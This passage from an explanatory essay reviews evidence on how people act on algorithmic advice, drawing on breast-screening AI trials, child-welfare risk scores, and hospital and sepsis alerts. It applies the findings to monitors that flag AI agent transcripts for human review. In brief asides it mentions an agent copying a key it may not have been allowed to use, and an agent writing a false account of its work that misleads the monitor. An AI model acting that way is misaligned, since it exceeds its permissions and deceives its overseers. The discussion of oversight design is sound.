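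The accepted alerts also led to 337 recalls of women in whom doctors found no cancer. About 38% of the recalls that followed an alert led to a cancer diagnosis, which is fairly good for breast screening and compares with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow up these women for two to three years to find out.

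Radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with the AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but that difference could be due to chance.

The alerts could account for most of the extra cancers detected. The 204 cancers found after an alert amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, and the estimated total gain was 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read every scan and might have caught some of them.

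In the AI group, radiologists saw the "normal" tag before reading the scan, so it could have anchored them. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans. In the control group, where they couldn't see the tags, radiologists found 25 among 107,164, a rate that would have given about 36 in the AI group. Perhaps the tag made some radiologists look less carefully, since their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged scans and 30 seconds for scans with no message. But the cancer counts are small, and radiologists recalled about 1% of the women with tagged scans in both groups, so they don't seem to have dismissed more of these scans when they could see the tag.

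### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

PRAIM's main weakness is that the radiologists decided, scan by scan, whether to use the AI. Some read the "normal" scans in the AI's software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for examining suspicious images. The AI group therefore contained more easy scans. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it.

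Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis to correct for this. They gave the most weight to cases in which the radiologists were about as likely to use the AI as not, given who they were and whether the AI had tagged the scan as normal. The estimate stayed similar under several other methods, and a test with a made-up treatment showed almost no effect, as it should. These checks make the result more credible, but they can't rule out every hidden reason for choosing the AI. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

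The alert results depend less on this correction. Each alert came after a radiologist had called the scan normal, so a change of mind can be seen in a single case without comparing groups. Asking radiologists to look again without AI might also have uncovered a few of the cancers, but probably far fewer than an alert that marks the suspicious area.

### A risk score that also decides who reads the scan

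MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score before reading the scan. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists turned on these marks only at the end of their reading.

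The score indicated a scan's rank rather than its probability of cancer, because the developers had set it so that about a tenth of scans would receive each value. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports cancer detection rates by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 5,000 women with scores of 1 to 7, one in 212 with scores of 8 or 9, and one in 14 with a score of 10.

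The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, and expected that those who knew how common cancer was at each score would dismiss low-risk scans more readily and be more careful with high-risk ones. Signal detection theory supports this. If a radiologist's d′ is 2.5, the formula for the ideal cutoff puts the cutoff for scores of 1 to 7 about 2.4 standard deviations higher than the cutoff for a score of 10. But the formula assumes that the radiologist's evidence is independent of the AI's. Both come from the same image, so a radiologist who made the full shift would count some evidence twice, and the right difference is smaller.

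In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the researchers flagged roughly the top 1% of scans as "extra high risk" and told radiologists to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them, so they were not simply following the AI.

The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

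| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. It also met the researchers' preset standard for being no worse on interval cancers, which allowed up to 20% more than in the control group. The uncertainty interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more.

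ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The AI group did have 82 of them and the control group 93, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within the follow-up period. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, with no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive type, so they think early detection was probably worthwhile in many cases.

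### Why MASAI can't separate routing from display

The trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the AI-supported procedure as a whole led radiologists to find more cancers.

But the two groups differed in several ways. In the AI group, most scans had one reader instead of two, radiologists saw a score before reading and marks afterwards, and they had instructions to recall most of the women with the highest scores. The trial cannot separate the effect of showing the score from the effect of changing the number of readers, because no group had only one of these changes. Hiding the score would not have been enough to separate them, because radiologists worked from separate lists for single and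 double reading, and the list itself indicated the level of risk.

The display probably contributed more to the extra detections than the routing did. Every scan in the control group had two readers, so the routing only removed readings. An earlier analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that a second reader detects about 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. Removing most second readings should have lowered the detection rate, yet it rose by 1.4 per 1,000. The score, the marks and the instruction are the most likely reasons, though a lighter workload could also have left radiologists more alert. How much each contributed is unknown.

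A small reader experiment can therefore reveal more about output formats than a trial with 100,000 women. Dratsch and colleagues controlled the suggestions, and Agarwal and colleagues controlled which information each radiologist saw, so they could trace changes in people's answers to specific information. But the experiments were less realistic, because no patient depended on the answers and the simulated AI in the mammography experiment was wrong on 30% of the later images, which may be unlike any product in use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography experiment's figures directly to practice. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt AI-supported screening, MASAI is much better evidence than either experiment. It is also better evidence than PRAIM, where radiologists' choices could have distorted the comparison.

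### Advice before or after the reviewer's own judgment

An alert that appears after a radiologist has recorded a judgment can't anchor that judgment. It can only influence whether the radiologist changes it. In PRAIM, the alert could only prompt a change from "normal" to "suspicious", so a wrong alert could cause an unnecessary recall but could not persuade a radiologist to dismiss a cancer they had already spotted.

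Advice that comes earlier can affect how radiologists search the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. They were less likely to look at the cancer, and they looked for less time. A radiologist who never looked at the cancer can't correct the mistake by thinking harder about the AI's reliability.

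The radiologists' judgment before a PRAIM alert was not completely independent of the AI, however. They could see when a scan lacked a "normal" tag, which meant it was more suspicious than most. They also knew that an alert would appear if they overlooked something highly suspicious, which may have made them less careful. A radiologist had called the scan normal in 56% of the cases suspicious enough for an alert, but the control group has no equivalent figure to show whether this share was unusually high.

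Radiologists may still use the AI's advice poorly even if they judge the case themselves first. Agarwal and colleagues estimated these mistakes partly from the answers of radiologists who had assessed every patient without the AI before seeing its probabilities. An alert that marks an area may be easier to use than a probability because it gives the radiologist something specific to check.

Showing the advice early may also have advantages. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which the radiologists could not see the AI's results. A high AI score sent a scan to a conference even if no radiologist had selected it. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, a much smaller gain than MASAI's 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI may have done better partly because its radiologists had the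 AI's information while reading. The comparison is weak because the studies used different software and procedures, but it is a reason not to assume that later advice is always better.

Recording the first judgment also makes it possible to tell whether a radiologist who agrees with the AI reached the same conclusion independently or just deferred to it. PRAIM's software recorded what radiologists thought before each alert, so the researchers could count how often the alert changed their minds and track what happened next.

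The main drawback of withholding advice until the reviewer has recorded a judgment is that someone has to read the case before the advice can help. Radiologists in these programmes read every scan anyway, but a company can't have people read 10,000 transcripts a week. It could still hide the monitor's score and explanation from the reviewers of the 111 flagged transcripts until they had recorded a judgment. The reviewers would know that the monitor had flagged every transcript they were given, so their judgment would not be fully independent. Adding an equal number of randomly chosen unflagged transcripts would make it harder to tell which ones were flagged, but would also double the 28 hours of reading.

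## Child-protection screeners given a risk score from 1 to 20

Screeners on a child-abuse hotline have to decide quickly whether to send an investigator, using only the caller's account and the family's records. If they doubt an AI's advice, they can't examine the case directly, as a radiologist can by looking at a scan again. They may never find out whether the child was in danger if they dismiss a call, but sending an investigator may put a family that has done nothing wrong through an intrusive investigation.

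Some US counties give their screeners a risk score. The best-known tool is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. It combines a score with a threshold rule for the highest-scoring calls.

### A rank with a default attached

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). The tool is for reports of other problems, such as neglect, truancy or drug use by parents, which screeners can dismiss.

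*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version of the tool worked. When a call came in, two statistical models used the county's records on everyone connected with it, including past child-welfare reports and criminal cases. One model estimated the chance that the county would later place each child outside the home, and the other estimated the chance of another call about the child. The tool turned each estimate into a rank from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest rank either model gave any child on the call.

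If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label. A screener could still dismiss the call if a supervisor approved. Unlike an ordinary threshold alert, which only draws attention to a case, this label also set the default decision.

### What a score of 20 means

Each score covers about a twentieth of the cases used to set the scale. A score of 20 therefore puts a child among the highest-ranked 5%, but it doesn't mean that removal from the home is almost certain. For a similar tool in a Colorado county, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) gives the estimated chance of removal within two years as under 0.5% for a child with a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Someone who read 15 out of 20 as a 75% chance of removal would overestimate the risk about fivefold.

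The Colorado tool displayed these probabilities in a corner of the screen, and workers knew that the risk rose unevenly with the score. But they appear to have used only the number from 1 to 20 in their discussions. Displaying a probability next to a simpler number may not be enough to get people to use the probability.

The number can also obscure what the model predicts. In the first version of Allegheny's tool, a 20 could mean a high chance of removal or just a high chance of another call. The county replaced that version in December 2018, according to its *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019), and later versions stopped predicting repeat calls. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says the model now predicts safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. But the county's web page on the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening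 Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". Some children suffer harm without a judge removing them, so a screener who thinks the score measures harm could misread even an exact probability.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

A fault in the first version allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to test whether screeners followed wrong scores. Database queries sometimes returned zeros where a family had a record, so some scores were based on incomplete histories. Most of the scores shown to screeners were correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with what screeners had seen and done. They analysed 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families with open investigations.

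Screeners clearly responded to the tool by choosing different calls to investigate. The overall share of calls they sent to investigation stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many families as it can. Among calls with a correct score high enough for the "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners sometimes departed from the scores, however. They investigated only 66% of the calls that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they looked into, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had good reasons to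 investigate the underestimated cases.

Screeners adjusted less for scores that were too high than one would hope. They were noticeably less likely to investigate an overestimated case only in the highest band. They also investigated 57% of the calls with mistaken labels, well above the overall rate of 45%. Those calls may have been riskier than average, but screeners probably investigated some families because of the fault.

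The test also can't distinguish a screener who notices a wrong score from one who never looks at the score. Both would base their decisions on the family's actual situation, so both would seem to correct the tool's errors. Screeners' behaviour changed after August 2016, so they can't all have ignored the tool, but some may have.

Among calls that should have carried the label, screeners investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed number made so little difference to these calls, it can't fully explain the rise from 58% to 71%. Perhaps introducing the tool also led screeners to study the records more closely.

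### Overrides and the gap between Black and white children

Overrides can introduce prejudice as well as correct mistakes. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied how screeners' decisions compared with those the Allegheny tool would have made alone. The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of that paper, reran the calculations. The table gives the corrected shares of children whose cases would go, or did go, to investigation:

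| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The tool alone would have produced a much larger gap between Black and white children than screeners did. Part of the difference comes from the cutoff, because the researchers assumed that every child the tool rated as high risk would be investigated, which was more children than the screeners chose. But a strict cutoff would still have left a gap, because the "mandatory" label alone covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a difference of 11.7 percentage points.

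The label covered 26.4% of all children in this analysis, although scores of 18 to 20 are meant to mark about the top 15%. This is probably because one high-scoring child was enough to apply the label to every child in the same call.

Screeners may have narrowed the tool's racial gap unintentionally, for example by discounting old records used in the score. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a screener who considered a prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant to the family's present situation.

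"Reduced" in the paper's title refers to a comparison with full automation, which the county never introduced. The gap hardly changed from what it was before screeners had the tool. Rittenhouse (2026) separately analyzed the tool's introduction and found that it reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. This finding is compatible with the comparison with full automation, because screeners can make fairer decisions with a tool than without it even if the tool would do worse alone. However, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who helped build the tool, worked with Rittenhouse on earlier versions of the study.

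It's less clear whether screeners using the tool were more accurate than the tool alone. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and screeners using it were right for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from the comparison. They also doubt that it's a fair test. The county can remove a child only after getting involved with the family, so an investigation can change the outcome that the tool predicts. Screeners were also trying to decide whether the child needed help now, while the tool predicts whether a judge will order a removal within two years.

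### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills measured harm to children with hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's decisions. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could look up the score after someone had read the caller's account aloud. For the others, the screen showed no score. Teams didn't have to use the score, and no score triggered an investigation by default. They recorded a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

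Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). They did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment (p = 0.046). The share of children with extremely high values on this index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, or roughly 20 fewer children. That last result is statistically stronger, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

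The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They investigated about the same number of children with and without the score, and having it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not.

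Notes from the meetings offer a possible explanation. The model used the family's history but not the new report, and the workers knew this. When workers had the score, their notes more often mentioned other children and custody, and more often related the current situation to past events. Both increases were only about four percentage points. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The researchers can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have reminded workers to think about the history.

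The trial compared a score with no score, so it can't show whether a colour, a verdict or a one-paragraph history would have worked just as well. Measuring only how often workers agreed with the score would have made the tool look useless.

### Would a default have done better?

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had forced teams to investigate the highest-scoring children. When teams couldn't see the scores, the children with a score of 20 whom they dismissed later came to more harm than the norm, by almost 0.6 standard deviations on average. When teams could see the scores, the difference was only 0.1. Forcing investigations might therefore have helped teams that had no score, but it would have added little once they could see one.

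They also compared the teams' results with a best case for letting the algorithm decide alone. The teams with scores did slightly better, but under realistic assumptions the difference was not statistically detectable. This result is weaker than the abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. The February 2026 revision also withdraws a claim in previous drafts of a highly significant reduction in health gaps between disadvantaged children and others, because a software problem had produced that test result. The estimated reductions are still large, but they could be due to chance.

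Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another western US county. From December 2021, morning teams there could see a score, but afternoon teams could not because of software limitations. Teams with access investigated fewer low-risk reports but did not investigate more high-risk ones, and the effect faded over time. Allegheny's evaluators had also seen a larger early effect partly fade. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could adopt a stronger default by investigating high-scoring reports unless teams give reasons for an override.

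Their argument relies partly on the finding that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. The model had an advantage in that comparison because it was trained to predict removals. The teams also had to decide whether the new report, which the model had no access to, met the legal standard for an investigation. The study was not randomised, and the researchers lacked reliable records of which earlier meetings took place in the morning. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Allegheny tool.

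The same county showed each score with a colour and a category from "very low" to "very high". Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just above and below each boundary between categories, which had nearly the same risk but different labels. Teams investigated reports just inside "very high" (red) more often than reports just below it, in "high" (orange). At the lowest boundary, the higher category unexpectedly led to fewer investigations, and the other two boundaries had no clear effect. A red label may influence people beyond the risk it represents, but the evidence is weak because only one of the four boundaries showed the expected effect.

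Showing the raw numbers instead of the categories would not have been better. The "very high" category began at a model output of 0.73 and contained about 17% of the reports the teams discussed. If the outputs had been true probabilities, at least 12% of all the children should have been removed within two years, but the recorded figure was about 2%. Incomplete follow-up is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

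*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 children's cases in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score during investigations placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors were handling investigations that had already begun, which may be why a prediction of removal influenced their decisions more.

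### What people need to reject a wrong score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's screeners could resist wrong scores mainly because they had other information. They heard what the caller had reported, and they could open the original records, which were correct even when the model's copies contained false zeros. The tool gave no explanation for its score. An explanation might have exposed the missing data, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the records. In one of the fact-checking experiments, people who received a written explanation opened fewer source documents.

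The fault was therefore a fairly easy test of human review. If the original records had been wrong, both the model and the screener would have been misled. A reviewer of AI agents could be misled in the same way if an agent wrote a false account of its work and the monitor based its score and summary on it. In the copied-key session, the most useful independent information would be whether the engineer had allowed the agent to use the key. A reviewer can't learn this from the monitor's score and summary alone, but may be able to settle the case in a minute by asking the engineer.

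Independent information helps little if screeners don't have time to look at it. In Haim and Vaithianathan's county, teams had at most about 15 minutes per report on average. In Colorado, the score helped mostly in cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Longer discussions may not be the reason, because teams also spent more time on difficult cases, where there was more to gain.

Reviewers also need the authority to act on their doubts. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a labelled call, and about a third of those calls still did not lead to an investigation. Screeners could evidently still disagree with the score, but the rule made this harder in only one direction, since they could investigate a low-scoring call without asking anyone. An AI company could use a similar default by pausing any agent with a very high suspicion score until a reviewer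 releases it. If reviewers need a manager's signature to release an agent but not to leave it paused, they will probably leave some harmless agents paused.

None of these studies varied the information, time or authority that people had, so the importance of these factors is inferred from places where review worked reasonably well. Experience may have mattered just as much. Allegheny's first users had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who have the score from their first day on the job will notice its errors as well.

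## Hospital alerts that interrupt the doctor and alerts that wait in the record

In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override the "mandatory" label. Hospital software usually puts less pressure on doctors. An *interruptive alert* opens a window that the doctor has to answer or close before continuing. A *passive alert* adds an icon or a line of text to the patient's record, where the doctor may not notice it. The same model with the same threshold can produce either one.

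### Two forms of one suicide-risk alert

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared the two kinds of alert at three neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. When a patient checked in, a model used their diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the software randomly chose which kind of alert to use.

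In six months, the model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, about 8%. For 289 of them, clinicians got a pop-up window as well as an icon in the patient's summary panel. For the other 307, they got only the words "elevated suicide risk score" in the panel. Hovering over those words opened the same window with the same options, so the only difference was whether clinicians had to look for it.

| | Pop-up | Notice in the record |
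|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians decided to assess about 11 times as often with the pop-up as with the alert that waited in the record. (Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times higher, but 18 is the odds ratio.) After a pop-up, they documented only about half of the assessments they had chosen to do. Some may have clicked the option and never followed through. Documented assessments were about six times as common with the pop-up.

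A year earlier, when there was no alert, clinicians in the same clinics documented assessments at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The passive notice therefore seems to have had no benefit, though it probably did no harm. The trial's published counts appear to include only assessments by clinicians who responded to the alert, so they may omit assessments by clinicians who didn't respond to it.

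### No recorded suicide attempts

The trial can't show whether clinicians assessed the right patients or prevented any harm. Hospital records showed no suicide attempts or episodes of suicidal thoughts in either group during the 30 days after the visits. The model's average risk estimate was just over 3%, so if the estimates were right, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide. With no attempts recorded, the true rate was probably below about 0.5%.

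The records may have missed attempts that other hospitals treated. The assessments are unlikely to explain the difference, because clinicians chose to do one at fewer than a quarter of the flagged visits. The model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. An assessment could still have helped a patient whose distress the records didn't capture, but the trial does not show how often that happened.

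Pop-ups were also rare. The trial's 71 clinicians got about four each in six months, so they had little chance to grow tired of them.

### From a reminder to a blocked prescription

Interruptions can be more or less insistent. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a Shanghai hospital whose software checks prescriptions against fixed rules. It flagged 123,914 of them in 2024, at three levels:

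| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 97% |

The hospital did not assign the alert levels at random, so the kind of error may explain part of the difference. Doctors dropped or changed 68% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but under 2% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. The mandatory alerts effectively took the decision away from doctors, who could not issue the prescription without changing it, so the 97% is not evidence that those alerts were right.

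### Why clinicians close most of the windows

Most hospital pop-ups get a response less often than Vanderbilt's did. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) counted 51 million alert events at Mayo Clinic hospitals in the first half of 2023, of which 3.7 million were interruptive (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*). Staff *override* an alert when they close it without taking the requested action. Eleven of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time and the rest 75% of the time.

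One of the eleven alerts prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time, so a pop-up about suicide risk does not guarantee a response like the one at Vanderbilt. Mayo's experts blamed the alert's design. Depression or a similar entry in the patient's list of past problems could trigger it even when the patient was in hospital for something else, and nurses could not request the assessment from the pop-up.

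Low precision can produce the same cry-wolf effect in hospitals as in the laboratory. If one alert in 20 is right, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 alerts a nurse sees will all be false. A nurse who dismisses alerts also misses evidence that might change their mind. If one alert in ten is right and the nurse investigates one in five, they will find two real problems in 100 alerts instead of ten, and could easily conclude that the system is right only 2% of the time.

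Feedback on dismissed alerts might correct this. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), clinicians discussed what would persuade them to act on a sepsis warning before they could see symptoms. One suggestion was experience with cases where someone dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis.

The number of alerts may matter as well as their precision. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them.

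An alert can also be correct under the system's rules and still be useless. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one year at an Alabama hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug, often after the allergy was recorded, so most of the overrides were probably sensible.

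But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expected a false alert and picked a meaningless reason to close it. Like the coding-agent users who approve almost every command, they may have been reacting to the window popping up more than to its content. A company that asks reviewers why they dismissed a monitor's alert could likewise collect meaningless reasons.

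Closing a pop-up takes very little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system where staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 interruptive alerts. That is less than five seconds per alert, which is hardly enough to read the message and check the patient's record.

A high override rate is usually called *alert fatigue*, but it doesn't prove that people have grown tired of alerts, because they may have ignored a useless alert from the first day. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that explained how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline. That requires someone to judge which alerts deserved a response, and only three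 of the reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

### Sepsis alerts that nurses kept answering

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe a sepsis alert in two emergency departments in San Diego. They set the threshold to catch 80% of cases. In earlier tests at that detection rate, about one in five alerts (20.1%) was correct.

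The alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart, and it listed the main reasons for the warning. The nurse could answer that there was no sign of infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Once the nurse answered, the system sent no more alerts about that patient for 8 or 12 hours. The model also did not score patients who were too unlike those in its training data, a restriction that had greatly reduced false alarms in earlier work.

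The departments received 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses left only 5.9% unanswered and chose to notify a doctor in more than half of the cases. Their responses stayed about the same for five months. They may have kept answering despite the low precision because alerts were infrequent and could be answered with a click. The study did not test a higher volume, so it can't show that the low volume kept nurses responsive.

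The death rate among sepsis patients fell to 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% that Boussina and colleagues expected from earlier trends. That is 22 fewer deaths, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests, where about a fifth of alerts were correct. At that rate, the roughly 1,100 alerts would have correctly flagged about 225 patients with sepsis, of whom about 26 would normally have died, and the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Either the alerts were correct much more often than in the tests, or something else also reduced deaths. The study was not randomised, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant drop.

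The number of alerts per true case also depends on how much time is allowed for sepsis to develop after the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a widely used model from the software company Epic on 227,091 hospital encounters. They set the threshold in each of four health systems to catch 60% of cases. There were 4 to 8 alerts for every case that developed at any time during the stay, but 21 to 35 for every case that developed within 12 hours.

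A doctor who checks the patient and finds nothing wrong will probably remember the alert as false, even if sepsis develops three days later. The lower precision figure may therefore better reflect what doctors learn from experience. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but those that remained would still have low precision. The researchers did not measure how clinicians responded.

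A correct alert can also give a doctor no new information if it arrives too late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that an older version of Epic's model gave doctors a median of zero minutes' warning in two other emergency departments.

The sepsis alert system that Henry and colleagues studied deliberately gave up some warning time by waiting for a sign of organ trouble, so that clinicians could see for themselves that something was wrong. Clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. Henry and colleagues note that users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts. A monitor for AI agents could similarly wait until an agent has done something concrete, such as copying a key, but by then it may be too late to prevent the damage.

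### How to use a limited number of interruptions

Suppose that clinicians act on 40% of pop-ups and 4% of passive notices, roughly as they did at Vanderbilt. To keep the first figure from falling, the hospital limits itself to 300 pop-ups a month and uses them for the patients with the highest scores. The table shows how many patients clinicians would examine:

| Flagged patients per month | Pop-ups only, at most 300 | Passive notices only | Pop-ups for the top 300, notices for the rest |
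|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| 6,000 | 120 | 240 | 348 |

When more than 3,000 patients are flagged, passive notices lead to more examinations than the limited pop-ups, but most of the additional patients have lower scores. If 6,000 patients are flagged, and 20% of the 300 with the highest scores and 2% of the rest are real cases, the pop-ups lead to examinations of 24 real cases and the passive notices to only seven. Lowering the threshold further would not help much, because clinicians who act on 4% of notices regardless of risk will examine only about 4% of the real cases.

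An engineer who does other work while an agent runs is in a similar position to the neurologists, whereas a reviewer whose job is to read flagged transcripts will open them anyway. Suppose the monitor from the copied-key example uses the stricter cutoff and interrupts the engineers, who investigate 40% of its alerts. They would look into 44 of the 111 alerts and four or five of the 11 real problems.

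With the looser cutoff, the extra alerts might make them respond less often. If they responded to only 25% of alerts, the rate for most of Mayo's interruptive alerts, they would investigate 129 of the 515 alerts but still examine only about four of the 16 real problems.

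## Worklists and document reviews ordered by a model

A model can also reorder work that is already waiting for people. Someone eventually reads every scan in a radiology queue, so the order affects only how long each patient waits. In a large document review, people usually stop long before the end, so the order also determines which documents nobody reads.

### Moving scans up the queue

Triage software analyses each scan as it arrives and moves suspicious ones up the worklist or notifies a radiologist. Unlike the risk score in the Swedish breast-screening trial, it doesn't change how many people read the scan. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes software that looked for bleeding in CT scans of the head. For three months, it changed suspicious scans from "routine" to "stat" (urgent) on the live worklist. The median wait for a report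 was 19 minutes for those scans and 512 minutes for routine ones, according to *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*. The radiologists didn't know that software had changed the order, so they reported these scans sooner because of their place in the queue rather than because of a warning about their content.

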